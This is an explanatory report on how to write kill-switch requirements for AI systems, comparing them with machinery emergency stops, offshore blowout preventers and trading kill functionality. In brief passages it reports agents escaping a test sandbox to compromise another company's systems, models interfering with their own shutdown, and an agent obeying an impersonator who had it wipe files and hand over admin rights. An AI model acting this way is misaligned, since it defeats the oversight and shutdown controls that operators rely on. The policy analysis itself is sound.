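# Kill-Switch Requirements for AI Systems: Requiring a Shutdown Control and Specifying How It Must Work

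## What a kill-switch requirement is and what it has to settle

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any arrangement that lets people stop the system, or cut off access to it, in an emergency. It is rarely a single physical switch. A company that runs a large model in several data centres stops it by closing accounts, network connections and programs, and different people may control each of these. A kill-switch requirement is a legal duty to have such an arrangement.

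A kill switch is a containment control, a safeguard meant to limit the harm once a system has begun to misbehave. Other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are meant to prevent the misbehaviour. Containment also includes running a system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the open internet. Containment can fail too. In July 2026, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools) under test at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

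Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty statutes, standards, international agreements and company frameworks and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. In three of the seven, including the European Union's AI Act with its "stop button" for high-risk systems, the requirement applies to a system in operation. In the other four, it applies to a service or its use. Several bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would add American requirements. Such texts usually lack a specification, meaning a statement of what the control must do, under which conditions, how fast and how reliably, in enough detail for someone to test it. A legal duty to have a control is underspecified if it does not settle what counts as a working one.

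### One name for three arrangements

Journalists and commentators use "kill switch" for a duty, a power and a promise.

A kill-switch requirement obliges a firm to be able to stop its AI system. Semafor used the term this way in July 2026, when it reported on a US bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice. The duty applies before anything has gone wrong, and a firm can comply for years without shutting anything down.

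The term "kill switch" can refer to a government's power to order a firm to stop. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) uses it for an order the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A shutdown order is only as effective as the firm's ability to carry it out, and a law can create either the power or the ability without the other.

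The promise is a company's commitment not to proceed with a model it judges too dangerous. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no switch, although Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, told Fortune readers that the companies had accepted "a so-called kill switch". Each company agrees to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

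The Seoul text does not oblige a signatory to be able to halt a model that is already running. A generous reading of "deploy" could include continued deployment, but the commitments name no means of withdrawal, no time limit and nobody to give the order. They are also voluntary, and Sloan pointed out at the time that they had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. In PYMNTS's *AI Firms Agree to ‘Kill Switch’ Policy, Raising Concerns and Questions*, Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology firm UST, raised two questions that remain even with an actual shutdown control: what is an unacceptable risk, and who decides?

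### Places to stop a hosted model

Most customers use the leading models as a hosted service. A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Customers send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The servers run the model on each request, a step called inference to distinguish it from training, and send back the output. The weights never leave the developer's servers, as Rozenshtein notes of Claude.

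In practice, a deployed model is many copies running in many places. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company serves Claude. Anthropic offers Claude through its own API and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on three families of chips. Each model is too large for a single chip, so engineers split it across tens of chips or more, and routing software sends each request to one of several pools of servers.

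An operator can intervene at several points along this path. The mildest step is to block one account, which leaves other customers unaffected. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a scale of measures for developers: blocking particular users, capping the number of outputs per hour, filtering outputs or removing features, forbidding certain uses and, at the far end, shutting the model down. The paper argues for this range of options because customers come to depend on a model, and a company that can only shut it down completely will hesitate to do so.

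Closing the API cuts off all outside customers at once, but it does not stop the company's own use of the model. This matters because OpenAI's July 2026 incident began in an internal test. To end internal use as well, the operator has to stop inference on every server that holds a copy of the model.

Even then, an agent may carry on for a while. A model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into action. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email outputs a request, and the program that holds the mail account sends it. The program needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys to the accounts and services it uses. If the operator stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If somebody revokes one credential, the program may retry or find another way to do the same thing. If somebody shuts down the server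 running the program, another person can start it elsewhere, and the model stays available to everyone else who uses it. Stopping the agent at any of these points doesn't recall messages or reverse payments. Control is also divided, because the developer usually runs the model, while the customer or a cloud company runs the program and holds its keys.

The computing cluster, the linked servers and chips that do the work, sits beneath all of this. Withdrawing the hardware or cutting its power stops whatever runs there, though a power cut may also destroy logs that investigators would need. Perez found no instrument in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The obstacle is only partly technical. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI work at the data-centre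 level, but they judged that controls built into the chips lacked even functional prototypes.

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, so Perez argues that a shutdown mechanism must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All these interventions depend on the developer or a cooperative partner running the machines, but some customers run models on their own systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility into the model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Anthropic had an incentive to stress its lack of control, because it was contesting its designation as a supply-chain risk. The claim is still plausible, because a developer has no channel for sending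 a stop command to a network sealed off from the outside.

Models with openly released weights are even harder to shut down, because anyone can download the weights and run them without an account or an API. The developer can take down the download page and switch off its own servers, but existing copies will still run. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues limited their scale of restrictions to hosted models, calling the measures "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones. Barnett and colleagues likewise judged that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very difficult once they are public. The remedies they list mostly come before release: securing the weights, limiting open publication, or designing models that run only on particular hardware, which they placed at the lowest level of readiness. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security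 company Check Point made the same point about AI in general, noting that it sits on phones, laptops and data-centre networks and that "you'd have to find all of it" first.

A shutdown requirement therefore has to specify which copies of a model it covers. If it covers every copy, it would in effect ban open release, because no developer could comply after publishing a model. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, developers can comply, but an unknown number of other copies will keep running even if the shutdown works perfectly.

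### The eight questions

A specification for a kill switch has to settle eight matters. Each has already come up in practice.

1. What must stop? In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. As Perez relates, the company paused those internal activities involving Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls. Development of the model continued.

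2. Which copies count? When Anthropic repaired a routing fault in 2025, it deployed the fix on 4 September, finished the rollout to its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and reached Bedrock by 18 September. This was a repair and not an emergency, so the dates are no measure of how fast the company could shut a model down. They do show that a single change to "the model" can mean separate changes on separate platforms.

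3. What triggers the stop? Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, an agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam's AI law of 2025 has developers and providers act on a serious incident. An official in Seoul can thus move on a prediction, while a Vietnamese provider's duty begins with an event.

4. Who decides? In a case Perez cites, a stranger took command of somebody else's agent simply by adopting the owner's display name. At his request the agent wiped its files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off. A rule about who may give the order is of little use without a way to check who is giving it.

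5. How fast? At OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt therefore leads to a stop. But the clock starts with the alert, and misbehaviour that no monitor detects has no deadline at all.

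6. In what state does the stop leave the system? The aim is a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. An agent halted midway may leave behind scheduled tasks and half-finished transactions. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. That preserves evidence and does nothing for the unfinished work, yet it is the nearest thing to an answer that Perez found in force.

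7. How does anyone prove that the control works? The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals in 2026, and 79% lacked a tested capability to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reported. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact figure, but "tested" is the right word to ask about.

8. Who may restart? Anthropic restored the two models it had withdrawn in June 2026 in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block the demonstrated method of bypassing their safeguards. Perez found no instrument that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

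Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, could each truthfully tell a regulator that they "have a kill switch", even if their controls worked very differently, because the phrase is so broad.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Customers' access through the API | All inference, internal use included, and agents' queued tasks |
| Which copies count | Those on Alder's own servers | Those on Birch's servers and on two cloud platforms |
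| What triggers the stop | A confirmed death or major financial loss | Any serious alert that staff cannot explain |
| Who decides | The chief executive, after legal advice | The engineer on call |
| How fast | Within three working days | Within 20 minutes |
| State after the stop | Connections close; orders already placed go through | Agents cancel or complete open transactions; staff save the logs |
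| Proof that it works | A paragraph in a policy document | A surprise drill every quarter, with an outside auditor present |
| Who may restart | The product manager | A safety board, on written evidence that the cause is gone |

Suppose that on a Friday evening an agent built on each firm's model begins placing fraudulent orders. Birch's engineer could stop it that night. Alder's chief executive might still be waiting on Monday for confirmation of the loss, and the firm's plan does not cover some of the copies. If the rule required only that each firm "have a kill switch," a regulator could find no breach at either. Birch's engineer, however, is allowed to stop everything on an unexplained alert and will sometimes do so needlessly, and a hospital that relies on the model will bear the consequences.

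### Three ways to write the same duty

A kill-switch law could impose only a bare duty, such as "A developer shall maintain the capability to shut down its model." This duty specifies no device, measurable result or plan, so Alder complies on the first day. Lawmakers who want more can choose from three forms of rule.

A prescriptive rule specifies the design or the means. Such a rule might say, "The developer shall install, at every data centre that runs the model, a switch that disconnects the model's servers from all networks, and shall give the key to two named officers." An inspector can check compliance by walking through the building. But the drafter has to know the right design in advance. This switch would not stop an agent program running on a customer's server, and the rule would need rewriting whenever developers changed how they host their models.

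A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example: "Within 15 minutes of a stop command, no server under the developer's control shall produce output from the model, and the developer shall achieve this in at least 99 of 100 unannounced drills." Someone must still justify the 15-minute limit and the 99-in-100 threshold, and someone competent must run the tests. The rule also covers only what its drafter thought to measure. Under this example, a developer could pass every drill and still leave its customers' agents with working credentials.

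A management-based rule makes the firm write, follow and document its own safety plan: "The developer shall adopt a written shutdown plan that answers the eight questions, rehearse it every year, record the results and correct any fault." This leaves the legislature the least work because the firm supplies the answers, but it also lets the firm choose easy ones. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard of 2022 contains a private version of such a rule. It requires developers to describe a system's rollback plan and its support for turning features off, including how long each takes to reach all endpoints. Perez observes that these provisions assume the system can be stopped, though the Standard never requires anyone to build that capability.

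A single statute can combine these forms. For instance, it could set the 15-minute limit, leave each firm to plan how to meet it, and prescribe only the records that an inspector must be able to see.

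## Emergency stops on machines and blowout preventers on oil wells

The emergency stop, the red button on factory machines, is much older than AI kill switches. European machinery law states the results that the button must achieve, and technical standards add design rules, failure rates and tests. US offshore drilling law required rigs to carry a device that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well in an emergency. But before 2010, it required operators only to submit information showing that the device could cut the pipe, and it did not prescribe a test. The device on the Deepwater Horizon failed during the April 2010 accident, which killed eleven people.

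### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* shows that the directive already contained an emergency-stop requirement under the same section number, 1.2.4.3. Manufacturers therefore have long experience with the requirement.

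The new Regulation puts its emergency-stop requirements in Annex III, among the essential health and safety requirements. A manufacturer must fit one or more devices that enable people to avert "actual or impending danger". The exemptions cover hand-held machines and machines on which a stop button would not lessen the risk. People must be able to identify, see and reach the control quickly. It must "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and it must work in every operating mode. Once the control is pressed, the stop command holds until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it only permits a restart, which normally takes a second deliberate act.

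Neighbouring sections close some gaps. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after the command, and no piece it is holding may fall. The control system must withstand ordinary faults and foreseeable malicious interference. Users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment the tests require. Emergency stops must also remain a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one instead of guarding a blade.

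These requirements are far more detailed than "the machine shall have a kill switch", but an inspector still could not confidently fail a machine on them, because they put no number on "as quickly as possible" and set no limit on how often the button may fail. Harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, fill this gap. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may choose another route, but must then show with its own evidence that the machine meets the law.

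### How standards complete the requirement

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for the stop function. It sets functional requirements and design principles that apply whatever energy drives the machine. It uses the concept of a span of control, which is the part of an installation that a given button stops. According to Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, the usual design rules are that the stop covers the entire machine unless that would cause hazards, and that the button is red on a yellow background so people recognise it without thinking.

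A second standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), deals with electrical equipment and defines three ways to stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors and other actuators at once. The machine coasts to rest or mechanical brakes hold it.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

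Only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for an emergency stop. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a stray signal could start them while somebody is reaching in to free an injured colleague. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine. Category 0 relies on the fewest components, but a heavy flywheel may spin for a minute after losing power, and a category 1 stop can halt it much sooner by using power to brake it.

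ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels, from a to e. The grade depends partly on the average hourly frequency of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the stop unable to work. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level (ISO 13849-1) | Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) |
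|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | None |
| 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | b | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | c | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 | d | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | SIL 3 |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter again and lies beyond the scale of ISO 13849-1. For devices needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 counts failures per demand instead. SIL 1 then allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to meet at least performance level c or SIL 1.

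In an annex to the European edition of ISO 13849-1, ISO (2023) matches requirement 1.2.4.3 of the machinery directive to one clause of the standard. It adds that the clause covers only the safety requirements specification of the emergency stop. This means the designer has to write down what the stop must do before building it.

### One machine from statute to stopwatch

Suppose a manufacturer builds a robot that lifts panes of window glass with suction cups and lays them on a conveyor. The Regulation requires an emergency stop, so the manufacturer places one button at the operator's desk and another at the end of the conveyor. Both buttons must stop the conveyor as well as the robot, because a moving conveyor would push panes into the stopped robot. Under the Regulation, neither button may switch off the vacuum pump, because the pane would then fall, possibly on the person who pressed the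 button.

The designer then chooses a stop category. Cutting the power at once would slam on the arm's brakes, and the jerk could throw the glass. A category 1 stop is safer because the motors slow the arm over 0.6 seconds before a safety circuit cuts their power. The brakes then hold the arm in place while the vacuum stays on.

ISO 13849-1 bases the required reliability on how severe the likely injury is, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A crushed hand is a permanent injury, people seldom enter the robot's area, and nobody can dodge an arm at full speed, so the standard requires performance level d. The designer then adds up the failure rates of the parts. If the button contributes 0.5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, the controller 0.2 and the motor circuit 1.3, the total is 2, which falls within level d. For a robot that runs 4,000 hours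 a year, that means one dangerous failure in about 1,250 years, but across a fleet of a thousand such robots it means nearly one a year.

Under ISO 13849-1, the grade depends not only on the arithmetic but also on how the circuit is built and whether it detects its own faults. A common design for level d puts two relays in series, so either can cut the power alone. After every stop, the controller checks that both have opened. If one has welded shut, the other still stops the robot, and the controller prevents a restart until a technician has replaced the faulty part.

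Finally, the manufacturer's engineers test the result by pressing each button with the arm at full speed and full load, measuring the stopping time, and deliberately introducing faults. The manufacturer chose the figure of 0.6 seconds, which no statute contains. But it is in the technical file, so an inspector with a timer can check whether the robot meets it.

### The last line of defence on an oil well

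A drilling crew keeps oil and gas in the rock by filling the well with heavy fluid, called mud. If the pressure in the rock exceeds that of the mud, oil and gas enter the well. Drillers call this a kick, and an uncontrolled kick is a blowout. The blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of the well. In deep water, the stack sits on the seabed.

*Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives the fullest account of how a blowout preventer works. The CSB is a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, and Macondo was the well that the Deepwater Horizon was drilling. Most valves in the preventer's stack close around the drill pipe, but the blind shear ram has two blades that move in from opposite sides, cut the pipe and then seal the well. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout*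 (2012) compares the ram to massive metal scissors. The ram generally cannot cut the thick threaded joints between lengths of pipe, so the crew has to keep these joints away from the blades.

The crew can close the ram with a push button. On the Deepwater Horizon, a backup system called the deadman was designed to close the ram automatically if the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig, as it would in an explosion.

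US regulations before the accident mostly specified what equipment rigs needed. They required remotely controlled preventers with blind shear rams, a store of pressurised fluid for fast closure, and two control units (pods) so that one could take over from the other. They did not require a deadman on rigs like the Deepwater Horizon, and neither the regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test one. Crews had to operate each component once a week, but they could satisfy that rule by closing the shear ram at low pressure. In an emergency the deadman used a separate high-pressure circuit, which nobody had to test.

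By 2003, section 250.416(e) of the federal offshore rules required operators to submit information showing that their shear rams could cut the pipe in the well under the highest expected surface pressure. It did not prescribe a test or set a required success rate.

### What the regulator's own studies had found

The offshore regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, had commissioned studies of this question. WEST Engineering Services' *Mini Shear Study* (2002) collected data on 14 newly built or upgraded rigs. Seven had skipped shear testing. Of the seven tested at the surface, five cut the pipe and sealed. When the engineers allowed for the extra pressure at each rig's maximum rated water depth, three of the six rigs with usable data passed. WEST could therefore show that 3 of the 14 rigs had adequate shear rams for deep water. The sample was small, and some of the untested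 rigs may have been capable, but their owners had no test results to show it.

The industry's standard shear test no longer reflected the drill pipe in use. Manufacturers had made pipe thicker, stronger and less brittle, which helps drillers but makes the pipe harder to cut. In one pair of tests, cutting newer pipe took almost 2,000 pounds per square inch more pressure than cutting older pipe of the same nominal specification. The standard test still used 5-inch pipe of a weaker steel, with no pressure in the well.

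A formula in WEST Engineering Services' *Shear Ram Capabilities Study* (2004) shows how much that matters. It estimates the cutting force as

F = 0.577 × S × A

where S is the yield strength of the steel, the stress at which it permanently deforms, and A is the cross-sectional area of the pipe wall. The standard test pipe has a wall area of about 5.3 square inches and a minimum yield strength of 105,000 pounds per square inch, which gives a force of roughly 320,000 pounds. A 6⅝-inch deepwater pipe with a wall area of 10 square inches and a yield strength of 135,000 needs about 780,000 pounds. One large preventer listed in the study delivers 717,000 pounds at normal operating pressure. It would pass the standard test with a wide margin and fail on the deepwater pipe. The real margin is worse, since WEST found that this formula often underestimates the force required, and water depth adds to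 it.

WEST also described the 1979 Ixtoc blowout off Mexico, in which the crew closed the shear rams on drill collars, the very thick pipe near the bottom of the drill string, and the rams could not cut them. An estimated 140 million gallons of oil escaped. The regulator therefore had this case and two sets of engineering evidence years before Macondo.

### Why the preventer failed at Macondo

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon's crew noticed the blowout late. They first closed a valve that failed to seal, then another that briefly stopped the flow. Minutes later, gas exploded on the rig. The explosion probably cut the rig's links to the preventer, the situation the deadman was designed for.

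Both of the blowout preventer's control pods were faulty. In the blue pod, bad wiring had drained the battery, so the pod was dead. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the valve that closes the shear ram, so that two electric coils meant to work together opposed each other. With both coils live, the valve would have stayed shut. But a second battery had also run down and disabled one coil, which left the other free to open the valve. The CSB wrote that these two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out", which is probably why the deadman worked that night.

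The ram closed on a bent pipe. According to the CSB, briefly sealing the well had created a large difference between the pressures inside and outside the drill pipe, which buckled the pipe and pushed it off centre. The blades could not cut all of the pipe but punctured it, and the flow resumed. The well discharged oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

Some of this reconstruction remains uncertain. The CSB could not fully rule out that the weight of pipe above the preventer caused the bend, because BP and the preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, did not supply the data it wanted. Earlier inquiries had left open whether the deadman worked on 20 April, since an underwater robot also triggered the ram two days later. There is no doubt, however, about the physical obstacle. Claims Journal (2011) reported that Det Norske Veritas, the Norwegian company that examined the recovered preventer for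 the Interior Department and the Coast Guard, had already concluded that a section of pipe caught between the ram blocks kept them from closing.

On other days, the rig might have been lost even if the pipe had been straight. For nearly all of its drilling at Macondo, the crew used 6⅝-inch pipe, which the blind shear ram could not reliably cut, according to Cameron's published method. The ram had cut such a pipe once, in 2003, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. Staff at Transocean, the rig's owner, knew about the limit and planned to work around it by first closing a stronger ram that cuts but does not seal, then closing the blind shear ram. The deadman was meant to work without the crew, but it could not perform that sequence, so someone still had to be at the panel.

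Redundancy hid the wiring faults. After the accident, the industry adopted a test in which the crew cuts power and hydraulic pressure and checks whether the ram closes. The CSB pointed out that a preventer with one dead pod passes this test, because either pod can close the ram. The Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed with fresh batteries. Cameron's factory test would have caught the faults, because it checks each electronic unit separately. The glass-lifting robot's controller similarly checks each relay individually after every stop.

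### What the Well Control Rule fixed

The Interior Department required a deadman on such rigs within months of the accident. Its new offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), later issued much fuller requirements in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), better known as the Well Control Rule. Its main additions respond closely to what went wrong at Macondo. Deepwater preventers need two shear rams and must be able to centre the pipe while cutting it, according to BSEE's *Well Control Rule*. Independent third parties certify the cutting capability under stricter rules. The rule also requires a physical inspection every five years and real-time monitoring of the well, according to WilmerHale's *Interior Releases Final Rule for Blowout Prevention Systems and Well Control* (2016). Under BSEE's *§ 250.734*, operators had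 until April 2021 to give the deadman its own subsea supply of pressurised fluid.

Most of these are prescriptive rules, but the 2016 text also required a result. The preventer had to be able to close and seal the well at all times, including under the flow expected in that well. This was ambitious, because a study for BSEE (2015) had reported that manufacturers did not design shear rams for flowing wells. Five facilities could test rams under flow, but none could reproduce both the flow and the pressure at Macondo. An operator can therefore certify the ram only from milder tests and calculation.

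Later revisions changed the rule less than the politics around them might suggest. The 2019 revision kept the second shear ram and the third-party requirements, and allowed operators to use monitoring data "in a more performance-based way", according to BSEE (2019). It also narrowed the sealing duty to flow caused by a kick. The 2023 revision restored the words "at all times" but tied the duty to the largest kick that the well's design can tolerate. It also gave operators 90 days to begin analysing a preventer failure. BSEE (2025) then listed the 2023 rule for revision under a presidential order on energy. The February 2026 proposal would extend the 90 days to 120, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*, and clarify some reporting duties. BSEE (2026) said it would not change the equipment's operating requirements.

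The requirement for a second ram is disputed. The CSB warned that the second ram can fail for the same reason as the first, and that on a smaller preventer it may replace a valve that would reduce other risks. A British review panel wanted the operator to demonstrate, for each well, that the system would work on demand, and declined to prescribe a number of rams. The CSB favoured that approach, but the approach depends on a regulator with the expertise to reject a weak demonstration. The American rule is cruder, but compliance with it is much easier to inspect.

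Norway went furthest in setting a numerical reliability requirement for blowout preventers. Its industry guideline, which the regulator can enforce, requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2 for closing a preventer around the pipe or over an open well, meaning fewer than 1 failure in 100 attempts. The guideline sets no level for cutting the pipe. Cutting damages the blades, so operators do not regularly test it, and nobody has enough results to estimate a failure rate.

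### The two controls against the eight questions

| Question | Machine emergency stop | Blowout preventer before 2010 | Blowout preventer after the 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Dangerous movement, including linked equipment | Flow from the well | Flow from the well |
| Which copies count | Every covered machine, each with its own stop | The preventer on each well | The preventer on each well |
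| What triggers the stop | Actual or impending danger | The crew's judgement | The crew's judgement, or loss of power, signal and hydraulic pressure |
| Who decides | Anyone who can reach the button | The rig crew | The rig crew or the automatic deadman |
| How fast | "As quickly as possible"; the manufacturer sets and measures the time | "Fast", with no figure in the regulation | 45 seconds for a subsea ram, through an industry standard |
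| State after the stop | Motors without power, held pieces secure | A sealed well | A sealed well |
| Proof that it works | At least performance level c, with tests | Information on file; weekly tests that omit the emergency circuit | Third-party certification and deadman tests; no failure rate for cutting |
| Who may restart | Whoever releases the button and then presses start | No specific rule after a cut | The operator, after retrieving, inspecting and pressure-testing the preventer |

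The law on machine emergency stops answers every question in the table, although it lets the manufacturer decide how quickly the machine must stop, and it restricts restarting by requiring a deliberate act rather than by naming who may do it. The old rules for blowout preventers look better in the table than they were, because several of the answers come from the nature of a well rather than from the drafters' work. Everyone already knew what had to stop, where it was and what a safe result looked like. The rules were weak mainly in requiring proof that a preventer would work, and this weakness was enough to allow one into service that could not do its job.

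### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel is the drill pipe, which got stronger between the 1990s and 2010 while the standard test for the preventer stayed the same. An AI developer can likewise have a shutdown control that worked for last year's model but does not cover a new cloud platform or a new way for agents to hold credentials. Testing only once, at launch, would not reveal this gap. WEST advised drillers to test or verify again whenever the pipe changes, and the equivalent for AI developers is a duty to retest after significant changes to a model or its hosting.

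AI shutdown controls can have masked faults like those in the pods. If a developer rehearses a shutdown by closing the API and stopping the servers at the same time, customers will lose access and everyone will record a success, even if the command never reached the servers. Only testing each control separately would reveal the fault. Both a blowout preventer and an AI shutdown can also be triggered too late, after the well is flowing hard or the agent has made its payments.

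The comparison with AI fails in other ways. The robot and the well each have one location, and a person standing next to the robot can see that it has stopped. Nobody can check a model this way when its copies run in many places. The safe state is also less clear for a model than for a robot arm, which can be held still, or a well, which can be sealed, because people may depend on the model to keep running.

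The reliability figures would be particularly hard to apply to AI systems. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails because manufacturers have tested and sold very large numbers of them, and relays wear out in fairly predictable ways. Software failures come from mistakes in the software, not wear, and appear whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore deals with software mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and check it, and does not assign it an hourly failure rate. Some AI models have also interfered with attempts to stop them, which neither industry has to plan for with a machine or a pipe.

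The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that use machine learning, and forbids them to act beyond their defined task and movement space. It generally excludes information technology equipment. An AI system that moves a robot arm therefore comes with a fully specified emergency stop, but the same system placing orders from a server does not.

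AI developers can test a shutdown more often than drillers can. A shear ram can damage its blades each time it cuts a pipe, so the industry has to rely on samples, calculations and closures on an empty well. A developer can move customers off one group of servers, stop the model there, measure how long the shutdown takes and start the model again, as often as a regulator asks. These tests would not prove that a worldwide shutdown works, but they would produce the repeated measurements that Norway's guideline lacked for cutting pipe.

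## Kill functionality for trading algorithms

A trading algorithm resembles an AI agent more closely than a robot arm does. It determines by itself whether to buy or sell, when, at what price and in what quantity, and it acts through other people's computers. European firms that run such algorithms have needed a "kill functionality" since 3 January 2018, the date given in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. This is probably the oldest legal requirement for a kill switch in software that acts without a person approving each step.

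An order is an instruction to buy or sell. It may wait at an exchange until somebody takes the other side. It then executes, and the firm can no longer withdraw it. The firm's position is what it holds or owes as a result. The European duty concerns orders that are still waiting.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, requires kill functionality. In an emergency, an investment firm must be able to "immediately" cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

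The identification duty makes a partial stop possible. Suppose a firm runs forty algorithms and one starts placing absurd orders. If every order is labelled with the algorithm that placed it, the firm can cancel that algorithm's orders and leave the other thirty-nine trading. Without these labels, the firm would have to cancel all its orders or none, and it would be tempted to wait. AI developers have the same problem with agents that share an account or a set of credentials.

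Firms soon asked whether they had to connect all their systems to one button. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they did not. "Procedures and switches" suited to the firm's systems are enough, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. A firm with three trading systems may therefore keep three switches, as long as one decision can trigger all three.

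CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page from a trading-software supplier's manual, shows one way to meet the duty. The user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the request to purchases or sales. The software then asks for confirmation, which takes a few seconds but prevents an accidental cancellation. Article 12 leaves this trade-off to the firm.

### The exchange's switch and the American rule

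A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel its own orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) therefore also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or the regulator has suspended the member. The venue can suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or the clearing firm that guarantees the member's trades. Venues' membership conditions must include a policy on using the kill functionality.

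The second switch works because every order must pass through a venue that knows its members. The closest equivalent for a hosted AI model would be a duty on the cloud company that runs the servers, but an agent can act through thousands of websites and services that have no membership list.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the rule, which requires a broker with direct access to the markets to maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, are erroneous in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief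 executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

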